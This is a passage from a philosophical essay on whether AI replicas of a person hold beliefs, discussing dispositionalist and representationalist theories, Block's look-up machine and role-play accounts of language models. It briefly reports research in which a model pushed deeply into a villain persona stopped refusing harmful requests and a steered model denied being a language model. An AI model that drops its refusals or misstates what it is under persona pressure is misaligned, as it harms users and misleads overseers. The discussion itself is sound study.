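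After fitting the model on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder tested it on new ones. They inferred *z* from a language model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable language models and much lower for the weaker ones. Letting each case have two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference.

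The predictions also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model on two of the three domains and two of the three ways of stating the terms, then tested it on the third of each. The statistical model remained highly accurate for the most capable language models. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they did an equivalent decision worded differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion rather than inconsistency. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

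For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about such matters. A model's stated probabilities also predict its decisions, which answers the suspicion that they are just words. But the decisions are themselves answers to one-off questions, and the prompts supply the goals. The experiment therefore shows what a model treats as likely when given a goal, but very little about what it wants.

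This kind of coherence is also not enough for belief. A hospital's kidney-risk calculator, connected to a list of thresholds, would be perfectly coherent, but nobody needs to attribute beliefs to it, because its formula predicts its output just as easily. Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with other explanations is therefore still necessary. It favors attributing beliefs to the language models, since no short formula predicts their behavior across kidneys, Werewolf and social science. Smolin and Wilder say that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

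### What a test of a replica would need

Mara's replica would need the same kind of test on subjects Mara has opinions about, such as the bridge, the ferry and whether the council keeps its promises. Mara would have to answer the same questions herself. Sixteen prompts on each of 500 subjects would require 8,000 answers from her, so a real study would have to be much smaller.

The researchers would first check whether one number for each subject predicts the replica's remaining answers. If it does, they would compare the replica's numbers with Mara's. A replica that consistently treats the chance of the bridge failing as 20%, when she treats it as 80%, has a belief about the bridge, but it differs from hers. Current replicas might well fail this comparison, since those that Ahn and colleagues studied missed most of people's individual leanings.

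The values of *a* and *b* would be informative too. If Mara dislikes gambling, she will refuse some bets that her own estimate favors, and a replica that took them could share her belief but not her attitude to risk. A very coherent replica could also be a poor copy. If Mara's answers about the ferry depend on the question's wording, an accurate replica's answers should vary in the same way, and no single number will predict either set of answers well.

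The researchers would also have to repeat the test in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two of their models reason about a case several times, starting afresh each time, and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Mara's replica could therefore reach different degrees of belief about the same bridge in two conversations. If this happened regularly, it would make more sense to attribute beliefs to the replica in a particular conversation, as Chalmers does, than to the trained model as a whole.

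Even a perfect result would not settle whether the replica shares Mara's beliefs, because a system that only tracked how strongly she believes things, and answered accordingly, would produce the same numbers.

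## Does speaking as someone else count as believing what they say?

An actor playing Hamlet says that his uncle murdered his father. He doesn't believe it, and says it only because Hamlet would. Mara's replica may likewise call the bridge unsafe only because Mara would. Checking its answers for coherence can't show whether it believes the bridge is unsafe, because a good performance is coherent too.

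A dispositional theory can handle ordinary acting. An actor may say on stage that his uncle is a killer, but if his real uncle phones during the interval, he is glad to hear from him. Only a small part of the actor's behavior fits the belief that his uncle is a killer, so he doesn't count as believing it. But if a replica does nothing except answer as Mara, it has no other behavior to compare with those answers.

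### Masks and mimics

A disposition is masked when something keeps it from showing, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. It is mimicked when something makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. For example, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it will come apart when struck if a man tears it up whenever he hears the sound it makes. During a play, the script masks an actor's belief that his uncle is harmless and mimics the belief that his uncle is a murderer.

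Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, did not settle whether the dish is fragile. Fragile things usually break by what he calls a "direct and standard process", and the dish would break in another way. He thought calling it fragile would be either misleading or false, and said he had "no idea which". He contrasted it with HIV, which people call lethal even though it kills by weakening the body's defenses so that other infections can kill the patient. So only some dispositions require a standard process.

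If belief is like fragility, then to believe the bridge is unsafe, the replica has to call it unsafe in the standard way, which presumably starts with taking it to be unsafe. A dispositionalist can't require that, because taking something to be true is believing it, so the theory would define belief in terms of itself. Belief therefore has to be more like lethality. Schwitzgebel accepts this when he says it doesn't matter what produces a believer's dispositions.

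Lewis also asks where the cause of a response lies. He gives the example of Willie, a weak and peaceful man whose very big brother is neither weak nor peaceful. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the disposition to hurt them belongs to the brother, because the cause of the harm is in him.

By this standard, fine-tuning a replica on Mara's letters is more like a glassblower treating a new joint to make it less fragile than like the man who hates styrofoam tearing up a dish. He steps in when someone strikes the dish, whereas the engineers finish their work before any neighbor asks about the bridge. Whatever produces the warnings is now inside the model. If a fine-tuned replica is pretending, the pretence must also happen inside the model.

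A replica that depends on a prompt is more like Willie, since the model would stop calling the bridge unsafe if someone deleted the pages about Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Sungho Choi's view that the dish is disposed to break when struck near the man, but not in his absence. Similarly, the model is disposed to call the bridge unsafe when it has Mara's pages, but not without them. The disposition to give her warning belongs to the model and the prompt together.

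### Two interpretations of the same answers

Suppose a driver asks the replica about the bridge and gets a warning. On the sincere interpretation, the replica believes that the bridge is unsafe and wants to tell the truth. On the imitative interpretation, it believes that Mara would call the bridge unsafe and wants to continue the conversation as she would.

Both interpretations predict the warning. They also make the same predictions about the bus route, the ferry and everything else, as long as the sincere interpretation includes the assumption that the replica has all of Mara's opinions. It has to include her manners too, since she keeps quiet about the bridge at dinner with the engineer, and someone who cared only about truth would speak up. The imitative interpretation has the advantage of explaining both the silence and the warnings by a single desire. But it replaces each belief about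 the town with a more complicated belief about Mara, so it isn't obviously simpler.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, uses Dennett's intentional stance to give an account of what a model believes and wants. He asks ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answers Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also says that Balzac was not in Rome that day, and that a fan who wants to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding. He concludes that models have millions of beliefs, although in another trial ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris.

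People speak because they want to inform, warn or comfort someone, and they have these desires because they are social animals with needs. A model has no needs, so Frankish credits it with only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. In the same way, a chess computer wants only to play chess. Frankish calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they believe a great deal and want almost nothing. He credits people with more desires because their speech is connected to much else that they do.

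If Frankish is right, the replica doesn't want to warn the driver, or even to assert anything, but it could still believe that the bridge is unsafe. Truthfulness is one of the game's rules, so a model can say that the bridge is unsafe because it believes so and the subject has come up. However, on Frankish's account, an instruction can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction. "Answer as Mara would" looks like such an instruction. If it is, the replies no longer have to be true, and the belief behind the warning is a belief about Mara.

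Frankish considers a similar choice between interpretations, in which ChatGPT either has a belief about Balzac's wedding or believes only that a certain sentence is a good move in the game. He suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same replies, which would make them "notational variants". A defender of the replica might hope that the same is true of the sincere and imitative interpretations, and a researcher can test this. What Mara would say differs from what is true whenever she is mistaken or out of date, so the researcher can look for cases where the two interpretations may predict different answers.

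### Tests that could separate them

In the last row of the table, the model has also read inspection reports that call the bridge sound.

| Test | Sincere interpretation | Imitative interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt asks for the engineer's answers | It may play the engineer, but still thinks the bridge is unsafe | It says whatever the engineer would say |
| The model learns that builders have replaced the bridge, and Mara hasn't heard | It says that the bridge is now safe | It goes on giving Mara's warning |
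| Someone asks it to drop the role | It has no role to drop, and repeats the warning | It may give a different answer |
| It gains something by being right | It repeats the warning, if it has weighed the reports and rejected them | It may switch to what the reports say |

Changing the prompt is the easiest test to run, but a changed answer proves little. Mara could imitate the engineer at a party and say that the bridge was perfectly sound without changing her mind about it. Checking which dispositions survive the change of role is more informative. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment with Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. A helpful assistant that was only playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model that researchers had pushed more deeply into the character did not refuse them. Similarly, if Mara would happily insult the council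 but her replica politely declines, the politeness probably comes from the assistant playing her.

The test with news works only if the model gets the news outside Mara's conversation. If the driver tells the replica about the new bridge, both interpretations predict that it will change its answer, because Mara would change hers if told. Engineers could instead train the model further on the town's newspaper, or put the news in the prompt with a note that Mara hasn't seen it.

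In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers used prompts to assign human occupations to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and questioned it about its role. In one reply to a direct question, the model described itself as a large language model but also an engineer. When the researchers altered its internal activity to push it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't playing a role. An admission doesn't settle much either. A replica could admit to being a language model and still call the bridge unsafe, so the researcher has to ask about the bridge as well.

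Rewards work on people because people want things. A replica whose only goal is to continue as Mara would will respond to the offer of a prize as she would. Engineers could instead build the reward into training by reinforcing true answers. A model already trained on the inspection reports would probably switch to true answers quickly, while one without them would have to learn from its mistakes. But because training changes a model, a quick switch would suggest only that the model already had the information. It wouldn't show that the model had held a different opinion all along.

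### The dispositionalist's reply

A dispositionalist can answer that pretence is never a separate objection. Suppose the replica matches Mara completely. If someone asked Mara to drop the role, she would ask what role they meant. If they offered her money for the truth, she would say that the bridge was unsafe and expect to be paid. She hasn't heard about the new bridge, so she would keep warning people about the old one. The replica would do all this too. If it steps out of character instead, or mentions something that Mara couldn't know, the match was incomplete and step 2 of the replica inference is false. For a dispositionalist, pretending is itself a pattern of dispositions, which includes being ready to stop when the play is over, so a replica with no dispositions of that kind isn't pretending.

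This reply overlooks dispositions that conversation doesn't reveal. Mara's verbal dispositions are dispositions to respond to words, but engineers can also delete a replica's prompt or retrain it, which nobody can do to her. Suppose the replica has taken in the news about the new bridge but never mentions it in any conversation. After an hour of training for accuracy, it starts telling drivers to cross. Before the training, it matched Mara perfectly in conversation but also had a disposition that conflicted with what it said.

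The dispositionalist could compare retraining to brain surgery. A surgeon might be able to change Mara's opinion of the bridge, but that wouldn't show that she is only pretending to hold it now. The comparison works fairly well for retraining, which alters the model itself, but much less well for prompting, because a model follows a prompt's instructions much as an actor follows a director's. The objection from pretence is therefore harder to answer for a prompted replica than for a fine-tuned one.

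A human spy who took Mara's place and never broke character, even when alone, would be a different kind of counterexample. She would warn everyone about the bridge while silently thinking that it was sound. Under phenomenal dispositionalism, those thoughts count against her believing the warning, even though nobody else could detect them. A replica without experiences has no silent thoughts, so it isn't pretending in the way the spy is. But under the same theory, it also lacks the experiences needed for full belief.

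### Is anyone pretending?

An actor who plays Hamlet has opinions of his own. Similarly, if a replica is only playing Mara, it seems something must be playing her, and that thing might have opinions of its own.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) denied that speaking as a character counts as believing what the character says. They held that the model underneath has no beliefs or goals of its own, so that "it is role-play all the way down". They were writing about base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training from feedback. If a base model receives a description of a helpful assistant followed by a question, it continues with the kind of answer that such a character would give. Shanahan and his colleagues compared it to an improviser because it keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the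 conversation goes on. Similarly, a model playing twenty questions doesn't choose an object at the start. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

They treated honest mistakes in the same way. A model trained before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 may say that France are the champions. In their view, the model doesn't literally believe this but is playing a truthful character who knows what a well-informed person knew in 2018.

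Shanahan and colleagues also suggested ways to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary when the user regenerates them, but if it is playing an honest character with false information, they will stay much the same. A dishonest character's answers may be consistent with one listener but change with another, as when a crooked car dealer lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. These tests can distinguish honest characters from dishonest ones, but not belief from role-play, because a well-played Mara would answer as consistently as a sincere one.

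In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects that role-play normally requires someone with real mental states. An improviser's character sounds angry because the improviser intends it to. If a model intends nothing, something else must explain why treating it as a role-player predicts its behavior so well. One possible explanation is that models combine patterns from human writing without any overall author. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The comparison suits base models, which drift from one voice to another, better than it suits later systems, which keep a steady character while they take in new information and work with other agents.

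Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how far their account applied after further training. Beckmann and Butlin recount that many researchers have since come to think this training gives a model a stable default character, the helpful assistant. Other roles seem shallower. For example, prompting a model to play Charles Darwin appears to leave its internal representations of what is true largely intact. So when a current model answers as Mara, the assistant may be something like an actor behind the role after all.

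*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes Chalmers's view that Claude "realizes" the assistant instead of role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with a case close to Mara's replica. If the model receives a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born, it will write Kennedy's answer, 1917. Lindsey found it odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. Realizing only its own conception of Kennedy sounds a lot like role-playing him.

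One way to distinguish speaking as a character from believing what it says is by how long the character lasts and how much of the model's behavior it affects. The Kennedy transcript shapes what the model writes only while the transcript continues, but training shapes the assistant's replies on almost every subject. If engineers fine-tuned a model until Mara was its default character, Mara would be more like the assistant than like Kennedy.

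### Are characters only projections?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the companion that users seem to be talking to is an illusion. Each reply in a conversation is processed separately, perhaps in a different data center, and in his view only the transcript connects them. If he is right, nothing lasts long enough to hold Mara's opinions across replies, and neighbors who chat with her replica are imagining the Mara they seem to be talking to.

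In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that characters belong to the conversation, so it doesn't matter how many machines produce it. They compare chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man, Chuck, befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck and his brother separately guessed at Wilson's thoughts, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. But two neighbors who disagree about what Mara's replica thinks of the ferry can ask it and both revise their guesses to fit its answer. This is a good reason to deny that the character exists only in the neighbors' heads, though it doesn't show whether the character is sincere.

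Keeling and Street's other comparison is a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which people act as imaginary characters. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. The players' beliefs about their characters explain every move, as well as what happens when Callum interrupts the game to complain that Roberta is acting out of character. An observer could also predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard as well as to the players, but doesn't need to. So Keeling and Street conclude that the queen has no mind of her own.

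They don't think a language model is like Roberta. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and outside conversations a trained model's output often makes no psychological sense. They therefore attribute the beliefs to the character and treat the model as the machinery that produces it. They argue only that this is plausible if an interpretationist theory like Dennett's is right, and they leave open whether characters are conscious. They make an exception for very thin characters. If a user writes only "You are a pirate", that instruction is enough to explain the pirate talk. The same would apply to a replica of Mara based on one sentence about her, but not to one based on years of her letters.

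With a replica, the assistant character may be playing Mara. In that case, the comparison with Roberta counts against attributing Mara's beliefs to the replica. If the assistant reappears whenever someone asks for it, an observer can explain the whole conversation by attributing many beliefs about Mara to the assistant, while attributing Mara's own beliefs would explain only the part where she speaks. If only Mara ever appears, the observer can't explain the conversation through the assistant, and the beliefs belong to the Mara character.

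The assistant may believe what it says even while playing Mara. Actors sometimes agree with their characters, as a pacifist might in a play against war. Suppose the model knows about the bridge only from Mara's letters, which describe cracked piers and rusting cables. The assistant then has good reason to think the bridge is unsafe, and it may give the driver the same warning if someone asks it to drop the role.

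## Why do representationalists say that matching words is not enough?

If a replica matches Mara in every possible conversation, talking to it cannot show whether it believes what it says. Representationalists would look inside it, because they think belief depends on how a system produces its words as well as on the words. The classic argument for looking inside uses an imaginary machine that could talk sensibly for an hour without thinking.

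### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. They keep only the conversations in which the second person's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, a machine randomly picks a conversation from the list that begins with it and prints the second sentence. After the person types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

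Block suggests that the programmers make the replies convincing by imitating a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha. They could use a psychological theory of her to decide exactly what she would say. His machine is therefore a verbal replica. If the programmers chose Mara instead, the machine would give her warning about the bridge, and her opinion about the bus route if the neighbor asked a follow-up question. But it only matches strings of letters, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, so a machine without it presumably has no beliefs either.

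The list would be extremely long. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also describes a smaller machine, which stores one reply to each thing the person might say at each point in the conversation. If the neighbor spoke three times, with ten possible remarks each time, this machine would need 10 replies for the first remark, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, or 1,110 in all. With 10¹⁵ possible remarks and 50 turns for each party, the last turn alone would need (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. That is far fewer than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, but still far too many to store, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

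### Which premise the machine attacks

The programmers have given the machine Mara's verbal dispositions, at least for an hour. If it still has no beliefs, those dispositions are not enough for belief. Block's example is therefore an objection to step 1 of the replica inference, in any version that counts only verbal dispositions.

Block extends the argument to bodily action. He imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible series in a given time is finite, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each. A robot built this way would act just as a person does in every situation, but it would only be looking up what to do. So if Block is right, giving Mara's replica a body would not be enough to make it a believer.

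The objection is weaker against phenomenal dispositionalism. If the machine has no experiences, it lacks many of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel's theory requires, so he can deny that it fully believes anything, regardless of how it finds its replies. He and Block would then agree about the machine for different reasons.

Block's machine is a bigger problem for interpretationism. An observer can dismiss ELIZA because a short table of stock responses predicts what it will print. Nobody could use a table with 10⁷⁵⁰ entries to predict anything, so the observer would do much better to assume that Block's machine thinks the bridge is unsafe. By Dennett's usual standard, the machine would then be a believer. Dennett saw the problem when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference, and he proposed that an intelligent system must also produce its replies by a method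 that avoids this kind of explosive growth. Block answered that this is a condition on internal processing, so Dennett had conceded his point. Block seems to be right, though the condition is very weak.

### Three replies to Block

Nobody could build the machine, but Block says he needs only a logically possible case, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. Superficialists can't easily object to this, since Schwitzgebel himself uses impossible beings to explain what superficialism implies. The size of the list does matter for actual replicas, though. No language model could store anything like 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so a model that could handle any conversation would have to work out its answers in some other way. Block's argument therefore counts against a theory of belief, but it is not direct evidence that an actual replica is mindless.

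Another reply is that the thinking behind the machine's words belongs to its programmers. Block agrees, and compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is clever. But the belief behind the machine's warning is Mara's. The programmers need to know that she thinks the bridge is unsafe, but they need not think so themselves.

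Block denies that this reply deprives every computer of thoughts of its own. If engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is even though the parents helped produce it. When the look-up machine makes a pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun in advance, but the people who trained Mara's replica on her letters need not have considered what it would say about the bus route. Block adds that a look-up machine created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, so its lack of intelligence ultimately depends on how simple its processing is.

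A superficialist can also say that the machine believes. This is easy to accept if the claim concerns only belief*, since the machine meets Schwitzgebel's five conditions as well as Mara does. It is much harder to accept that the machine literally believes the bridge is unsafe. A superficialist who says this can point out that intuitions about a list larger than the universe may not be reliable. Even so, Block's example weakens purely behavioral theories, because their defenders have to explain away a reaction that most people will share.

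Block's argument does not establish representationalism, however. He concludes only that looking up replies is not thinking, which leaves open what thinking requires. He also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, although their minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

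### The wooden believer

Schwitzgebel describes an even more extreme case than Block's machine, a balsa-wood being that outwardly acts just as a believer would. He says both behaviorism and the interpretationism of Dennett and Davidson imply that it has beliefs.

The wooden being shows clearly what behavioral theories imply, but it is weaker evidence against them than Block's machine. Block tells us how his machine works, and it seems mindless because the method is so crude. The wooden being has no method, and while some people will feel that it obviously can't believe anything, others won't really be able to imagine it, because they keep supposing that something inside must be guiding it.

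Schwitzgebel also considers the reverse case, a being whose internal architecture is as much like ours as possible but who has none of the relevant dispositions. Suppose a man had the same structures in his head as Mara, but had no inclination to avoid the bridge, warn anyone about it or worry when his children crossed it. It would be odd to say that he believed the bridge was unsafe. This is a good objection to the view that having a certain structure is enough for belief. Most representationalists can agree with Schwitzgebel about the man, though, because they also require the representation to have some effect.

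### Beliefs as representations in use

Jerry Fodor, one of the leading representationalists, held that people think in an inner language, the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a simplified spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into the first cell of column A, the computer forms a sentence in its own code that means "numerical value 4 in cell A1". If column B is set to twice column A, the computer applies that rule and forms another sentence, meaning "numerical value 8 in cell B1". On Fodor's view, Mara moves in a similar way from an inner sentence about the bridge to one about the bus.

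Her inner sentence counts as a belief because of how she uses it. It has to be available when she draws conclusions or works out how to get what she wants. Philosophers often say that such a sentence is in her "belief box". A builder hoping for the repair contract might want the bridge to be unsafe, and he would have a sentence with the same meaning in his "desire box".

Fodor argued that thoughts must be made of parts that people can rearrange. Someone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can normally also think that the mouse sees the tiger. This is easy to explain if both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. Other representationalists accept that thoughts have parts but compare thoughts to maps, whose parts people can also rearrange.

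Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a theory like Fodor's and explain in more detail what makes a representation a belief. They hold that a representation is a belief only if it obeys the general laws that psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They support the theory with several facts that they think dispositionalists can describe but not explain.

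### What causes an inference

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition to act produces nothing until a mental event, such as the activation of a representation, sets it off, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. A dispositionalist might say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this underlying cause must be either neural or psychological. Nobody has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to each belief, and the natural psychological candidates are representations, so a dispositionalist who chooses them has accepted the representationalist view.

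The dispositionalist could instead deny that beliefs cause anything, but that is hard to reconcile with how people make inferences. Mara believes that the bridge is unsafe and that buses should avoid unsafe bridges, and these two beliefs together seem to cause her to conclude that the bus route should change. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". A 3 shown too briefly to notice then made it easier for them to respond to an 8, but an 8 did not make it easier to respond to a 3. If the sentence had merely made people associate the two numbers, the effect should have worked in both directions. The result suggests that people unconsciously drew the inference, and that the form of the sentence controlled which inference they drew.

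Schwitzgebel answers that "because" does not always introduce an underlying cause. For example, a glass can break because it is fragile, and a curve can get steeper because its equation is exponential. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), he compares the demand for stored contents to insisting that every extravert has an internal switch set to "E". Something inside extraverts explains why they enjoy parties, but it need not be a single item that corresponds to the trait.

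The representationalists have the better case on human inference, because they propose a mechanism and can cite evidence for it. But Schwitzgebel doesn't deny that there is a mechanism, and he allows that people may turn out to have a representation of *p* whenever they believe *p*. He denies only that believing *p* consists in having that representation, and evidence about what causes human inferences cannot settle whether it does.

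### Cards and names

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss a 1956 experiment in which people sorted playing cards. Some had to make a pile of spades and clubs, and others a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but people given the first instruction were much faster and made fewer mistakes. Representationalists explain this by saying that the second group represented the task with two negations, so when they saw a spade, they recognized it as a spade and then had to work out that it was neither a diamond nor a heart.

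A dispositionalist can easily say how the two groups differed. They would have given different answers if asked what they were doing, so their dispositions were not quite the same. It is harder for a dispositionalist to explain why the second group was slower. Adding slow sorting to the stereotype of believing that one must pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts would only restate the result. The experiment therefore favors representationalism as an explanation of how people carry out the task. It is less clear whether the experiment shows much about belief in general, since the effect might come from keeping an awkward instruction in mind.

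People can also believe something about a thing under one name but not under another. Suppose a visitor to Mara's town reads that the Harcourt Bridge is unsafe. Every morning he walks across what his landlady calls "the old bridge", not realizing it is the same bridge. He believes that the Harcourt Bridge is unsafe, but he would deny that the old bridge is. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, he has two representations of the same bridge and doesn't know that they go together. They object that a dispositionalist can only report that he reacts differently to the two names. Schwitzgebel treats cases like this as in-between belief, in which the visitor partly does and partly doesn't believe of that bridge that it is unsafe.

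The representationalist explanation is more informative here too. It predicts, for example, that a single remark from the landlady could connect everything the visitor has read about the Harcourt Bridge with everything he knows about the old one. Calling him an in-between case also seems slightly wrong, because he has two definite opinions that happen to concern one bridge, and he isn't wavering about either. A dispositionalist can avoid this problem by attributing the two opinions separately, each with its own pattern of dispositions, but would still need to explain what keeps the opinions apart.

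### One dollar or twenty

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely most on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they meet information that conflicts with their beliefs. In an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, people spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose. The experimenters then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that the task was fun. Afterward, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

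If rewards simply made people like a task, the result should have been the other way round. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it in steps:

1. Everyone found the task boring and then told someone that it was fun.
2. The people with $20 had an obvious reason for lying, which was a lot of money in 1959.
3. The people with $1 had lied for almost nothing, which suggested that they were bad people.
4. Like most people, they believed that they were good, and the conflict was uncomfortable.
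5. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, so that they hadn't lied.

Nobody went through these steps consciously. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments in which people rank a set of items, such as music albums, and then choose between two that they ranked about equally. When they rank the items again, the one they chose moves up and the other moves down. This happens even in people with amnesia who can't remember the choice. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that beliefs are real internal states with their own, often surprising, laws. For example, people enjoy a boring task more after lying about it for a dollar, and nobody would have included that in the stereotype of any belief.

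This is a good reason for psychologists to study more than the familiar stereotypes. But the tendencies to change one's mind after lying for little pay and to sort cards slowly are themselves dispositions. Someone with all of Mara's dispositions but no inner sentences would rate the boring task as Mara does, make the same mistakes with the cards and feel the same discomfort. The experiments support the view that people have representations, but they give no reason to deny that this person has beliefs. A dispositionalist can therefore accept all the results as discoveries about how human dispositions work.

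The experiments are more of a problem for a verbal replica. A replica of someone in the $1 group might copy her eventual opinion that the task was fun without having gone through any process like dissonance. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say such processes are part of what makes a state a belief.

### Believers with more than one store

Schwitzgebel argues that dispositionalism handles divided believers better, since it can call Juliet an in-between case, whereas a representation seems to be either in the belief box or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that people have several separate stores of beliefs, which can contradict one another, a view called fragmentation. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could go on believing all three because he never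 used them together.

On this account, Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. She draws on one store when she argues and on the other when a student's essay surprises her. Geraldine likewise believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't. In Schwitzgebel's description, she also harshly criticizes a friend whose child smokes it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that the topic activates both of her beliefs, which makes her uncomfortable, and that she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else. Like Moore and Botterill, they explain Ben's mistake as a failure to retrieve a stored belief.

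Schwitzgebel objects that saying someone believes two contradictory things is confusing without the details and adds nothing useful once they are given. He is willing to accept contradictory representations if there turn out to be good grounds for positing them, but he insists that "representation is not belief". He also points to a strange consequence of Mandelbaum's view. If someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will store that representation and so believe it, even while you reject it as absurd.

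The idea of separate stores may explain why Juliet's reactions fall into two groups, and it predicts which situations will bring out each group. That is an advantage over simply calling her an in-between case. But saying that she believes both things is no clearer than saying that she doesn't quite believe either, and the example of the paper dogs suggests that storing a representation is not enough for belief.

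### What Mara's replica would need

For a representationalist, two replicas could give exactly the same answers while only one of them believed that the bridge was unsafe. The difference would lie in how they produced the answers:

| How the replica produces Mara's warning | Does it believe that the bridge is unsafe? |
|---|---|
| It looks up a reply | No |
| It uses a representation that Mara thinks the bridge is unsafe | No, but it may have a belief about Mara |
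| It uses a representation that the bridge is unsafe | Yes, if the representation plays the role of a belief |

Block gives an example of the second kind. He imagines a robot that looks like you and contains a description of your psychology. When asked who its favorite philosopher is, the robot works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and gives that answer. Block then replaces the computer in the robot's head with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a Chinese manual about you. This person could produce the right answer without understanding the question or the reply. Block concludes that the robot seems to simulate your thoughts without thinking them, although he admits that this argument is incomplete.

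Representationalism therefore offers a way to tell whether the replica is sincere or only predicting Mara, which conversation could not settle. If the replica uses the same representation of the bridge to answer questions about buses, school trips and bets, without first working out what Mara thinks, then it is sincere. Containing the words is not enough, because a disk with Mara's letters on it contains the sentence "The bridge is unsafe", but nothing on the disk draws any conclusion from it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real language models contain the right kind of representation.

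In one way, this standard is easier to meet than Schwitzgebel's. Fodor's theory, as described above, doesn't mention experience, so a replica that felt nothing could still fully believe that the bridge was unsafe. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version is harder to meet. They claim that, in general, evidence against a belief causes discomfort and a belief grows stronger over time if nothing disturbs it. Nobody has shown that any replica feels discomfort, and the information in a trained model doesn't grow stronger while the model sits unused.

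Schwitzgebel replies that generalizations like these belong to the cognitive science of humans or mammals, whereas an account of belief in general should also cover aliens and future AI systems. This is a strong objection to defining belief by the whole list, but a weaker one to requiring only a representation, since aliens with very different minds might also have representations.

### How many beliefs are in the store?

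Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises three problems for what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, a believer normally has a representation with exactly the content of the belief, and this representation is either present or absent. It also holds that specific representations cause each action or inference through their contents.

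The problem of causal specification is about which representations a person activates when she acts. Suppose Mara reaches the turning for the bridge and goes the long way round. She believes that the bridge is unsafe, that its piers are cracked, that it might not survive the winter, and that the long way is safer. If the industrial-strength theory is right, there must be an exact answer as to which of these beliefs she activated. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no exact answer, and that several descriptions of her reason are good enough but none is uniquely correct.

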